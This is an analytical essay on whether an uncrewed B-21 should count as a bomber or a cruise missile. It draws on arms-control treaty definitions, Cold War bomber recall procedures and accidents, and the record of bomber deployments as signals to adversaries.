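A crewed aircraft carries the AGM-86B, which flies on its own only after the crew has launched it at a target. The missile is a good precedent for letting a machine carry out an attack that people have ordered, but it offers almost no evidence about leaving a machine alone with nuclear weapons while leaders are still deciding whether to attack. Banshee and Brass Ring might have provided some evidence if they had flown as planned.

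Lowther writes that planners expect most bombers, unlike the missiles they carry, to survive a nuclear mission, land at another site, rearm and fly again. This contradicts the popular belief that such a mission is a one-way trip. The United States has too few bombers to plan on losing many of them.

### How treaties and export rules define a cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article II, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air "through the use of aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path". To count as a ground-launched cruise missile, it also had to be a "weapon-delivery vehicle". Under Article VII, if either side had flight-tested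 or deployed a missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle.

None of these clauses mentioned whether the vehicle came back. The closest hint was in the rule for measuring range, which told inspectors to take the greatest distance a missile could fly before its fuel ran out, measured "from the point of launch to the point of impact". Although "impact" suggests a vehicle that ends its flight by hitting something, the measurement was hypothetical, and any aircraft that flies until its tanks are empty will hit the ground.

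New START used nearly the same definition of a cruise missile. The main differences were that the definition itself required the vehicle to deliver weapons and specified that it had to be "a missile". The treaty's separate criteria for heavy bombers did not depend on a crew. A bomber qualified if it had a range of more than 8,000 kilometres or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

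An uncrewed B-21 would have been hard to classify under these texts. As an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies on wings and delivers weapons, it would match most of the wording for a cruise missile. If its range exceeds 8,000 kilometres, as expected of an intercontinental bomber, it would also count as a heavy bomber under New START and fall outside the range limits of the INF Treaty. Optional crewing adds a further difficulty because both treaties classified weapons by type, and the same B-21 could be unmanned on one flight and not on the next.

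The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit exports, groups drones and cruise missiles together. Its strictest category covers complete uncrewed aerial vehicle systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, explicitly including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Members measure the range one way, even for an aircraft that normally returns. This makes sense for export control because a buyer could fly a reusable drone into a target, but it makes the category little guide to how the owner intends to use or control the aircraft. In 2020 the United States began to treat some slower drones more leniently, which loosened the grouping in practice.

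### Russia's complaint about American drones

The gap in the INF definition led to a diplomatic dispute. In about 2002 or earlier, Russia first used the treaty's private consultative commission to ask about armed American drones. It pressed the point publicly in July 2014, when Washington formally accused Moscow of testing a banned cruise missile. The Arms Control Association reported that, in a statement on the 28th, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States was producing armed drones that "clearly fall under" the treaty's category of land-based cruise missiles. The ministry repeated the charge the following June, according to the association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*.

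Russia's argument relied on a literal reading of the definition. A Predator or Reaper has no crew, propels itself, flies on wings, takes off from land and carries weapons, and the definition required little else.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), Thomas Moore, a former arms control specialist on the US Senate staff, replied that Moscow had not named a particular drone or given proof that any of them was a "weapon-delivery vehicle" in the treaty's sense. His first point was fair, but the second was weak, because the United States had been firing missiles from Predators for more than a decade. A better argument would have been that the Predator is a launch platform and the missile it fires is the delivery vehicle.

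In March 2015 Jon Wolfsthal of the National Security Council gave a simpler reply, that drones are not cruise missiles, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13* reported. The State Department explained the reasoning in a December 2017 fact sheet, which Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) quotes at length. In the American view, "missile" meant a one-way system, so the INF Treaty did not restrict "two-way, reusable, armed UAVs" (uncrewed aerial vehicles). The department listed five types of armed drone in American service, including the Predator and Reaper, and said Russian companies were developing armed drones too.

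Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, was still raising the issue in December 2018. He wanted the two sides to settle it within the treaty's legal framework, according to Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework*. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 with the issue unresolved.

That October, Ryabkov gave his account of the private talks, reported in TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*. He said the Americans had told the Russians to stop playing the fool, since everyone knew that a cruise missile has a "one-way ticket" and a drone flies back to base. The Russians, he said, replied that they understood this and wanted to write it into a protocol, but the Americans refused.

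If Ryabkov's account is accurate, the two governments agreed about the machines and disagreed about whether the text needed changing. Russia had a real case on the wording alone, because the definition did not mention whether the vehicle returns from its flight. The American reading fits the ordinary meaning of "missile" better, and negotiators in 1987 probably did not mean to ban reusable aircraft that barely existed. Russia's motives are also open to doubt, since it made the complaint public only when it faced an accusation of its own. But a short protocol would have required little of the United States, and it would have left a written rule for any later treaty covering uncrewed bombers.

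### Five tests for telling them apart

Missiles and bombers differ in more than whether they return to base. The table compares five systems by whether the vehicle returns, whether it can wait in the air, whether commanders can recall it, whether they can give it a new target after launch, and whether the weapon separates from the vehicle. The answers for an uncrewed B-21 assume that engineers complete that option and that it works as intended.

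| Test | Ballistic missile | AGM-86B | Loitering munition | Uncrewed B-21 | Crewed B-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it return? | No | No | Usually not, though some types can land if unused | Yes | Yes |
| Can it wait in the air? | No | No | Yes, often for an hour or more | Yes, possibly for days with refuelling | Yes, until the crew is too tired |
| Can commanders recall it? | No | No | They can often call off the attack, but may lose the munition | Yes, by data link | Yes, by radio to the crew |
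| Can it take a new target after launch? | No | No known means | Often, by data link | Yes, by data link | Yes, by radio to the crew |
| Does the weapon separate from the vehicle? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A loitering munition is a small, one-way flying bomb that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Those in service carry conventional warheads, but Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, might be able to circle and wait in the same way with a nuclear warhead.

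Recall and retargeting matter most for control because they let leaders change their decision after launch, which is not possible with a Minuteman or an AGM-86B.

Waiting matters because it lengthens the time during which control is needed. A ballistic missile is in the air for about half an hour. A bomber on a two-day patrol has to stay under control for roughly a hundred times as long, and an equipment fault or an intruder in its software could cause trouble at any point. Whether such patrols make war less likely is a separate question.

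The ability to return was decisive for the American position on the INF Treaty, but it also matters in practice for control. An operator who calls off a loitering munition can let it crash in an empty field. Nobody would willingly do that with a nuclear weapon, so recalling a nuclear-armed aircraft is safe only if it can fly home and land with the weapon aboard. DASH failed to do this too often to be considered reliable.

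Separation is mainly useful for distinguishing a launch platform from a delivery vehicle, and is a poor guide to control. A ballistic missile's warhead separates from its rocket and the AGM-86B's does not, yet commanders cannot control either weapon after launch. Separation affects control only when somebody has to order the release. The DASH controller could fly the drone all the way to the submarine and then decide not to release its weapon, whereas a ballistic missile releases its warhead automatically.

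The crewed and uncrewed versions of the B-21 have almost the same results on these tests, which therefore class the uncrewed version as a bomber rather than a large cruise missile. But it can be recalled or retargeted only while its data link works. If the link fails, a crew can follow its standing orders and use its judgement about anything they do not cover, while an uncrewed aircraft can only follow its programmed rule. If it is programmed to turn back, an enemy who can jam the link can stop the attack. If it is programmed to continue to the target, commanders have no more control over it after the link fails than they would over an AGM-86B, even if the aircraft later flies home.

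## The record of crewed bombers: recall, abort and accidents

In the late 1950s the US Air Force decided that a nuclear bomber crew should turn round and go home if no further orders reached them in flight. This rule did much to make bombers recallable, and a computer could follow it as well as a pilot. What else crews contributed is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from accidents.

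### How positive control launch worked

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs during the Cold War, feared that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground. On 1 October 1957 it began keeping some of them on ground alert, with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. That year 11 per cent of its bombers and tankers stood alert, according to SAC's official history of its alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991). The share reached a third in 1960 and a half in July 1961.

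Launching quickly meant that commanders might have to send the bombers off before they knew whether an attack was real. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret paper of 1958, describes the solution. General Thomas White, the chief of staff, called it "Fail Safe", and it later became known as positive control. On 1 March 1958 he had ordered SAC to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency, but no crew was to go on to its target without a specific instruction.

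Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* set out the steps for the public that spring. The sequence began when radar picked up an unidentified object. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, or a deputy chose one of scores of prepared war plans and sent its name to some or all of about 70 bases. The alert crews took off and headed for a control point on the way to their targets, without knowing whether the launch was a test. SAC expected to learn long before they got there whether the alarm was false, and to recall them if it was. A crew that reached the control point without a coded order to proceed had to turn back.

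A crew that received the order had to check it with its base, cross-check the message and the radio frequency in case an enemy had sent a decoy, and then wait for a further confirmation before acting. Normally only the president could give the final order, which Power would relay, but a group of senior officials could give it if the president was unable to act. Commanders could reverse the order until the crew dropped its bombs.

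The most important part of this procedure was that bombers turned back by default. In tests during the previous months, the order to proceed had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. The rest would have gone home, so in a real war SAC would have lost about a twentieth of its attack. If the rule had instead been to continue unless recalled, and recall messages had got through equally often, a false alarm involving 100 bombers would have left about five on course to bomb the Soviet Union. This protection ended at the control point. Beyond it, a crew with a confirmed order would presumably carry on unless it received a recall message by radio.

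*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) gives a slightly different account, in which the bombers would circle at their control points near Soviet territory until ordered to attack or return. White's memo is probably the better guide to the original rule, since he had just put it into force. Burr also shows how much officials valued the arrangement. In July 1960, National Security Council planners expected a new radar network to give at most fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack, and they doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles on a radar warning alone. Bombers could take off on the same warning and return if it was wrong.

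### The Soviet complaint of 1958

The Soviet government objected to these flights from the start. Until November 1957, Nikita Khrushchev had made only brief mentions of the danger of accidental war. He linked it to the American bombers that month, just after Power told reporters in Paris that some of the bombers were always in the air with weapons aboard. In April 1958 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested about flights towards the Soviet frontier, and Sobolev (1958), the Soviet delegate at the United Nations, asked the Security Council in a letter to act without delay.

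Much of this was propaganda. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), an American intelligence study, Moscow broadcast 249 commentaries on the flights in the two weeks after Gromyko's protest, only 15 of them to Soviet listeners. But the arguments are worth considering, because some would apply equally to uncrewed bombers.

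Gromyko first warned that American generals might not call the bombers back in time. This misdescribed the procedure, since under positive control a crew needed no recall message to turn back at its control point. He made a stronger point when he warned that if Soviet bombers took off too, each side could mistake the other's flight for a real attack. Positive control did not help with that, because Soviet radar operators might see the bombers coming but could not confirm what the crews would do next.

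Soviet officials also said in 1958 that they feared the crews themselves, whom people in the present debate usually describe as a safeguard. Khrushchev spoke of a pilot who might drop his bomb through "nervous derangement" or because he had misunderstood an order. In January 1958 the Soviet news agency TASS publicised a letter from a forensic psychiatrist, who claimed that thin air and frequent changes of pressure caused brief mental disorders in airmen.

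On 2 May 1958, at the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal for an Arctic inspection zone. A Soviet resolution against American bomber flights lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said the Soviets wanted to keep the bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, answered that only an end to the flights could prevent a spontaneous outbreak of atomic war. Both dangers were real, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and armed bombers in the air can alarm the other side and can crash.

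### Operation Chrome Dome and its accidents

Bombers on ground alert could still be destroyed before they took off, so SAC also kept some in the air at all times. It began testing this in 1958. In one test, from March to June 1959, a single wing kept five B-52s aloft continuously on 24-hour flights, supported by ten tankers. By early 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert missions.

The best-known phase was Operation Chrome Dome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) dates it from 1961 to 1968 and reports that as many as 12 armed bombers were in the air at a time. One route crossed the Atlantic to the Mediterranean, and another ran round Canada to Alaska. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC flew as many as 75 armed flights a day. Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes another mission, in which one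 armed B-52 circled above Thule in Greenland. Its crew watched the base's early-warning radar so that SAC would know if an attack had destroyed the radar.

The first major accident came in January 1961, within a week of Power's public announcement of the flights. The right wing of a B-52 failed, and the bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. The Nuclear Information Project dates Chrome Dome proper from that July, but the bomber was on the same kind of mission. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which draws on a declassified analysis by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the forces of the breakup pulled out safety pins that normally stayed in place until a person acted, and both bombs began the arming sequence.

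One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. Its arming switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later attributed the escape to "literally the failure of two wires to cross". The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. The Air Force never recovered one uranium-containing piece of the second bomb, and it paid for rights over the field to stop anyone else from digging there.

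On 17 January 1966 a B-52 approached its tanker slightly too fast during its third refuelling of the flight, off the coast of Spain. The tanker's refuelling boom struck the bomber's frame, and its left wing broke off. Both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the eleven people aboard. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell around the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up, and the United States shipped home 1,400 tons of soil and plants. The fourth bomb fell into the sea. The Navy sent more than 30 ships and needed 80 days to recover it.

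The last accident was at Thule on 21 January 1968. The crew of the B-52 had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. When the cushions caught fire, the crew used up every extinguisher aboard and tried to reach the base, but smoke filled the cabin and they bailed out. Six of the seven survived. The bomber hit the sea ice, and its four bombs broke apart and spread plutonium. Workers removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water over the following months. The crash was also a diplomatic embarrassment because Denmark, which governed Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was about to hold an election. The US embassy stressed that the aircraft had diverted to Thule, which concealed the fact that armed flights there were routine.

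If one of those bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the base, it might have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft watching it. That would have looked to commanders in Nebraska much like the attack the patrol was there to detect. Sandia's researchers had warned in 1959 that an accidental explosion might be mistaken for the start of a war.

The last two crashes on the list are less famous. In March 1961 a B-52 lost cabin pressure over California and had to descend to about 3,000 metres. It burned too much fuel at that height to reach its tanker, and the crew bailed out. In January 1964 turbulence in a blizzard tore the tail off a B-52 flying home across Maryland with two bombs aboard, and three of the five men died. SAC's official history omits both crashes and Goldsboro, and states that alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares, which is a reason to treat it with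 care on safety.

Between January 1961 and January 1968, SAC usually kept between four and 12 armed bombers in the air, or 28 to 84 years of flying in total. Four of these bombers crashed, not counting the one that was on its way home. That is roughly one crash for every 7 to 21 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. At that rate, a standing patrol of 12 would lose a bomber every 7 to 21 months. A modern aircraft should crash considerably less often, but patrols lasting days would still add up to a great many flying hours.

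Removing the crew would have eliminated some of the causes. An uncrewed B-52 would not have had cushions placed next to a heater, and it would not have had to descend so that its crew could breathe. But structural failure, turbulence and collisions with tankers can destroy an uncrewed bomber too. An aircraft that stayed up for several days would also refuel more often, and the Palomares accident began during refueling.

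SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the day after the Thule crash. According to SAC's history, the accidents alone would not have ended the programme, but the flights had also become too expensive, and the growing missile force could survive an attack without them. By 1966 SAC had already cut the patrol to four aircraft.

### The Minot-Barksdale error of 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its left wing. PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reported that the crew did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons. The flight was supposed to carry disarmed missiles, but staff at Minot had loaded the wrong set.

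The error got through several checks. Minot had once marked live missiles with orange cones and multiple placards, but by 2007 it relied on a single sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Four groups should have examined the missiles before take-off. *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a report from the military's media service, DVIDS, lists some of the failures: the team that towed the missiles to the aircraft did not inspect them, the control centre did not look up their status in its database, and the navigator checked only the missiles under the right wing, which were correctly disarmed.

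The bomber stood at Barksdale for about nine hours without a special guard before a munitions team there noticed the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. PBS reported that 36 hours passed before the Air Force had accounted for them. After an independent review, the Defense Science Board (2007) made 16 recommendations on the safety and control of nuclear weapons. In 2009 the Air Force created Global Strike Command, partly to restore attention to the nuclear mission.

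Most of the fault lay with people on the ground, and an uncrewed aircraft would have taken off with the same missiles. But the case weakens the argument that a crew keeps custody of a weapon simply by being near it. The B-52's crew sat a few metres from six nuclear warheads for the whole flight and could not have protected them as nuclear weapons, because they did not know the warheads were aboard. People on the ground also discovered the mistake.

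### What crews added to recall

An uncrewed bomber could follow most of the positive control procedure. It could fly to a control point, verify a coded order and turn back if none arrived. Like a B-52, it would need a radio link to receive a recall message. The case for a crew therefore depends on what people might do that the procedure did not specify.

One such task is judging a garbled or suspicious order, though SAC left its crews little room for this. An order that failed the cross-checks presumably counted as no order, and the crew would go home. A person might still notice that an order made no sense in the circumstances, even if it passed every check. This benefit is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, because neither SAC's history nor Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of Chrome Dome describes a crew doing so. There were probably few opportunities.

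Neither history records a bomber crew that refused an order to attack, and officials at the time worried far more about people who might attack without permission. In Sandia's 1959 study, the physicist Carl Carlson wanted bombs that could withstand "gross human misconduct, sabotage, and impulsive or psychotic actions". Power relied on a "Two-Man Policy" as well as on switches in the cockpit. After the novel *Fail-Safe* and the film *Dr. Strangelove* popularised the idea of an accidental or unauthorised bomber attack, the Air Force made a film, since released by the National Security Archive, to show how difficult such an attack would be. Refusal is also an awkward advantage for a government to claim, because a crew that can refuse a mistaken order can also refuse a valid one, and deterrence depends on the enemy believing that crews will obey.

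Crews dealt with faults in flight, with mixed results. The crew at Thule started the fire aboard their aircraft, fought it by hand and failed to put it out. The pilot over Maryland asked to climb in search of smoother air, but turbulence broke up the aircraft before he could reach it. But the Nuclear Information Project reports that nuclear-armed B-52s made several emergency landings at Thule in the 1960s. In those cases the crews apparently chose an airfield and landed the aircraft and its weapons safely. Lists of accidents leave out such flights, so they understate what crews achieved.

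These landings are the best evidence for having people aboard, but the Nuclear Information Project does not describe the faults, so it is hard to tell whether a remote operator or an automatic system could have landed the aircraft as well. The choice of airfield was also a diplomatic matter. Danish officials knew that bombers presumed to be carrying nuclear weapons sometimes landed at Thule, and they did not treat a genuine emergency as a breach of their ban. A government might be less forgiving if an uncrewed aircraft arrived carrying hydrogen bombs, though there is no precedent.

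The record gives the least support to the argument that a crew keeps custody of the weapons. In the crashes, crews lost custody when they left the aircraft or died. After the Maryland crash, the two surviving pilots came down some distance apart in deep snow, and their bombs lay in the wreckage until search parties found them. A crew would be more useful after a forced landing at an unfamiliar airfield, where it could stay with the weapons until guards arrived and tell local firefighters what was aboard. That is a sensible reason to want people on the aircraft, but the histories of these flights contain no detailed example of a crew doing this.

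### How much recall is worth

SAC routinely used recall in a limited sense, scrambling bombers for tests and false alarms and then bringing them back. Yet Time reported in 1958 that no bomber had ever reached its control point in an emergency scramble caused by unidentified radar signals, and SAC's history mentions no later case. During the Cuban missile crisis, armed bombers flew for weeks and came home, but they never received an attack order that commanders then had to withdraw.

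The ability to recall bombers might have mattered in some past false alarms. Burr describes one, which he dates to 1980, when warning systems showed 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, learned that the warning was false just before he was due to telephone the president. Had the correction come later, the president could have recalled any bombers he had launched, but not any missiles. This is a good reason to want recallable weapons, even though there is no documented case of a bomber recall preventing a nuclear war.

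Recall also stops working once a crew releases its weapons, and the type of weapon affects when that happens. A B-2 with gravity bombs has to fly over each target, so commanders can call it back until shortly before the explosion. A B-52 fires cruise missiles from far away. If a missile flies for three hours, leaders can no longer cancel that strike in the three hours before it arrives, although the bomber can still bring home any missiles it has not fired. Arming the B-21 with long-range missiles would make it safer from air defences but leave less time for recall.

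A bigger limitation is that American bombers are no longer routinely on nuclear alert. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered them off alert, and by the next afternoon crews at twelve bases had stood down the roughly 40 B-52s and B-1s then on daily alert. SAC could still prepare the bomber force within 24 hours. Evans and Schwalbe wrote in 2018 that bombers were still not routinely on nuclear alert and would probably return to it only in a prolonged crisis or after a policy change.

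Under that arrangement, recall is no help against a surprise attack because no bombers would be in the air. Evans and Schwalbe, who support nuclear bombers, concede that a small first strike could destroy the aircraft, their weapons and their bases together, and that this could tempt an enemy to strike before the bombers mobilise. Recall matters in a slower crisis, when leaders have had time to load the bombers and might want to launch them on an uncertain warning or fly them as a message to an adversary. Continuous uncrewed patrols would make recall relevant to a surprise attack again, but would mean returning to something like Chrome Dome.

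Bombers can be recalled after launch, and Evans and Schwalbe argue that bombers on high alert might also survive a first strike better than missiles in silos, which may have to launch on warning to escape destruction. Bombers would also be a hedge if an enemy learned to find submarines or if a new missile arrived late. Since the United States needs bombers for conventional war anyway, Evans and Schwalbe think the extra cost of a nuclear role is modest.

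Critics reply that the nuclear bomber is no longer worth keeping. Toenyes (2016), in *The Manned Penetrating Bomber*, recommends dropping it from the triad and spending the savings on submarines and ICBMs. He argues that officials have never properly debated whether it deters anyone or could retaliate if deterrence failed. He cites a 2009 study that predicted the triad would soon have only two effective legs, because US cruise missiles were ageing and there were so few B-2s. According to September 2015 testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *USAF Bomber Force Structure* (2016), the Air Force had 159 bombers, with about half available at any time, and only 11 or 12 usable B-2s.

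The plan to buy at least 100 B-21s and a new cruise missile has weakened the prediction about numbers. The objection about readiness still applies, because a larger fleet parked at a few bases with its weapons in storage would still be vulnerable to a surprise attack. The Air Force could reduce that risk without flying continuous armed patrols by returning crewed bombers to ground alert, a practice SAC adopted in 1957.

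## The record of crewed bombers: signalling to adversaries and allies

American bombers have not dropped a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but presidents have often moved them to show an adversary that the United States might fight, or an ally that it would help. Such deployments are now routine. The Air Force sent out bomber task forces, small groups of aircraft on temporary missions, 33 times in 2024, including ten times each in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Bombers Step Up Combat Operations as Demand Grows*. In October 2026, British and Norwegian fighters escorted a B-52 on a nuclear exercise, as Allison (2026) reported in *American bomber escorted by British and Norwegian F-35s*. All these bombers had crews, so their record is evidence of how well bombers work as signals but does not show whether uncrewed ones would work as well.

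### How a flight carries a message

A government that is bluffing can make the same threats as one that is not, so theorists of crisis bargaining look for actions that a bluffer would avoid. A state can spend money or effort that it will not get back, which they call a sunk cost. It can also tie its own hands by acting so publicly that its leaders would look weak if they backed down. *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, by Post and Sechser, compares the hand-tying explanation with the rival explanation that moving forces helps because it shifts the balance of power.

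A bomber flight could work in any of these ways. Removing the crew would hardly reduce its visibility, because the aircraft would look much the same flying past a border or standing on a runway.

Most of the cost of deploying a bomber would remain without a crew. The aircraft would still burn fuel and wear out, and it would be unavailable elsewhere. Scarcity probably matters more than the crew, since four B-2s are a fifth of the fleet, while four B-21s would be a twenty-fifth of the planned 100. Preparing a base can also be expensive. In September 2026, B-52s landed at Tindal in northern Australia for the first time since a $1.1 billion upgrade that lets the base support six of them, according to *B-52s Deploy for Bomber Task Force to Upgraded Australia Base* (Gordon, 2026).

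Commanders can also strengthen or weaken the signal by changing how many bombers they send and how close they fly. DefenceTalk's *Long Range Strike*, a summary of a RAND study, describes the difficulty of deterring an opponent without implying that an attack is imminent. An uncrewed bomber would allow the same adjustments as long as its data link worked, but an adversary might get used to one that stayed for days.

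An uncrewed bomber would not put a crew at risk. If an enemy shot down a crewed bomber, the deaths would put the president under pressure to retaliate, and an adversary who understands this may take the flight more seriously. North Korea threatened to shoot down a B-1B after one flew off its east coast in September 2017, as Zhao and Pyke (2017) recount in *Unseating the Lancer*. Crews are also at risk when no enemy is involved. A B-52 crash in June 2026 killed everyone aboard, according to Kim (2026) in *‘하늘의 자존심’ 美 공군 B-52 추락*, a column in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

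It is uncertain how much the risk to a crew adds to the signal, and survey experiments have tried to measure this by comparing crewed with uncrewed aircraft. Observers cannot see whether an optionally crewed bomber such as the B-21 has people aboard, so a government that wanted credit for risking their lives would have to convince the adversary that they were there.

### Four deployments and what followed

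In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American forces on nuclear alert. As part of the alert, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union, less than two years after the Thule crash had ended such patrols. Sagan and Suri (2003) argue in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon was testing his "madman theory" by trying to convince leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. He wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without the American public finding out.

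Even that explanation is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians could not give a definitive account of the alert, even with full access to the classified record. Soviet analysts, working from radar tracks and radio traffic, presumably also found its purpose hard to work out. If Nixon hoped to frighten Hanoi into a quick settlement, he failed, since the war went on for more than three years after the alert.

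Sagan and Suri also found that officials fought some of the president's orders and ignored others, while commanders carried out others more vigorously because it suited their own organisations. The activity Moscow could observe was therefore only partly what Nixon had intended. Removing the bombers' crews would not have solved this, because the people who passed on and interpreted the orders caused the problem.

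In March 2013, shortly after North Korea's third nuclear test, President Obama sent B-52s and B-2s over South Korea on flights that were meant to be public. General Robin Rand later told the House Armed Services Committee that the bombers flew nonstop from their American bases, released training weapons on a Korean range and flew home. Blackwell and Costanzo (2016), in *Busting Myths about Nuclear Deterrence*, treat the mission as a model for showing resolve. They point out that news outlets in China, Russia, Europe and both Koreas concentrated on the bombers' nuclear capability, although the B-2 flight was part of a regularly scheduled exercise.

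This is good evidence that people noticed the type of aircraft. An uncrewed B-2 would probably have made the same headlines, perhaps bigger ones. There is much less evidence that the flights changed North Korean policy, and the country tested another nuclear weapon in January 2016. The United States may also have wanted to deter an attack on South Korea and reassure its government. No attack followed, but nobody can tell whether the bombers prevented one.

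The Air Force had kept six B-52s on Guam continuously for about a decade, and in August 2015 six replacements happened to be arriving when tension rose in Korea. The commander of American forces in the Pacific asked to keep the extra six for longer because, as Rand put it, "We really like the presence." The visible force on the island had doubled at little additional cost, since the aircraft had already made the journey.

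Later that month, North and South Korea agreed to end the confrontation. The bombers may have contributed, but the two governments were also negotiating directly, and Rand offered no evidence of how Pyongyang had reacted to the aircraft. His account shows that an American commander valued the extra bombers, but it is weaker evidence of their effect on the people they were meant to impress.

In March 2025 the United States moved at least six B-2s to Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Half of Operational B-2 Force Deploys to Diego Garcia*, these were about half of the B-2s ready for operations, and they carried no nuclear weapons. TWZ's *Signs U.S. Massing B-2 Spirit Bombers In Diego Garcia* contrasted the move with the 2022 deployment of four B-2s to Australia, which many had already seen as a significant signal to China.

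The intended audience was less clear. American aircraft were bombing Houthi forces in Yemen at the time, so the B-2s had a possible military use as well as a symbolic one. A Strategic Command spokesperson described their purpose in general terms, as deterring strategic attacks, according to Iran International's *US confirms B-2 deployment to Indian Ocean as Yemen, Iran tensions flare* (2025). Asked whether the bombers were a message to Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied, "We'll let them decide," as the South China Morning Post's *US moves B-2 bombers to Indian Ocean military base* reported. His spokesman warned that the United States would act decisively if Iran or its proxies threatened Americans in the region, according to the Washington Examiner's *Satellite image shows stealth bombers in Indian Ocean*.

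If the deployment was meant to make Iran accept American terms on its nuclear programme, it failed. B-2s bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. Other B-2s had flown west over the Pacific as decoys, and people who spotted them on flight-tracking sites thought they were meant to force Iran to negotiate, according to Capaccio's *Decoy stealth bombers and Tomahawk missiles*. The U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites* confirms that the westward flight was a deception that very few people knew about.

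The trick helped the attack but may make later signals harder to believe. An adversary that sees American bombers moving has a recent reason to suspect that they are covering for an attack from elsewhere. That suspicion could be dangerous in a confrontation between nuclear powers, whether or not the bombers carry crews.

In January 2026 President Trump threatened another attack like the one in June 2025 unless Iran negotiated, according to *U.S. Military in the Middle East*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. By March, strikes on Iran were intensifying and B-1Bs were arriving in England (Scanlon, 2026, *US B-1B Lancers arrive at RAF Fairford as strikes on Iran intensify*). The 2025 attack had removed any doubt that the United States was willing to bomb Iran, yet the dispute led to strikes again. Doubt about American resolve was therefore probably not the main obstacle to a settlement.

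### What the statistics show

Single cases can be made to support almost any view of signalling, so political scientists have compared many of them. In *Flying to Fail*, Post (2019) examined 210 cases of compellence, in which one state threatens another to make it do something. She found that threats backed by military demonstrations in the air were less likely to succeed than those backed by land or naval demonstrations.

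Post argues that air mobilisations are weak signals because they cost less money and require fewer personnel than other military signals, commit leaders less politically, do not raise the risk of a clash, and barely change the balance of power. A target may therefore conclude that the sender wants to avoid anything more serious. On this account, an uncrewed bomber would be an even weaker signal, since fewer lives would be at stake. But the argument also implies that crewed bombers have little credibility of this kind, so removing the crew would sacrifice little of it.

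Her category covers air power in general, so the result may not hold for nuclear-capable bombers. It also differs from Post's finding, in her earlier master's thesis, that land, naval and air demonstrations were equally effective. In the thesis, higher sunk costs made no difference, but signals that tied leaders' hands increased compliance. If that is right, putting a crew at risk matters mainly because their deaths would cause political trouble, and the price of the aircraft hardly matters.

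The most direct test of bomber task forces is RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* (Martini, Radin and colleagues, 2023), which combined a statistical analysis with a review of earlier research, expert discussions and a case study of Ukraine. It found that bomber task force sorties and short naval visits had no statistically significant effect on deterrence. The flights might even have made adversaries more likely to test American limits. They could still have had a small benefit that the data could not detect. The research ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it covered conventional deterrence in Europe and the Middle East, not Korea or China.

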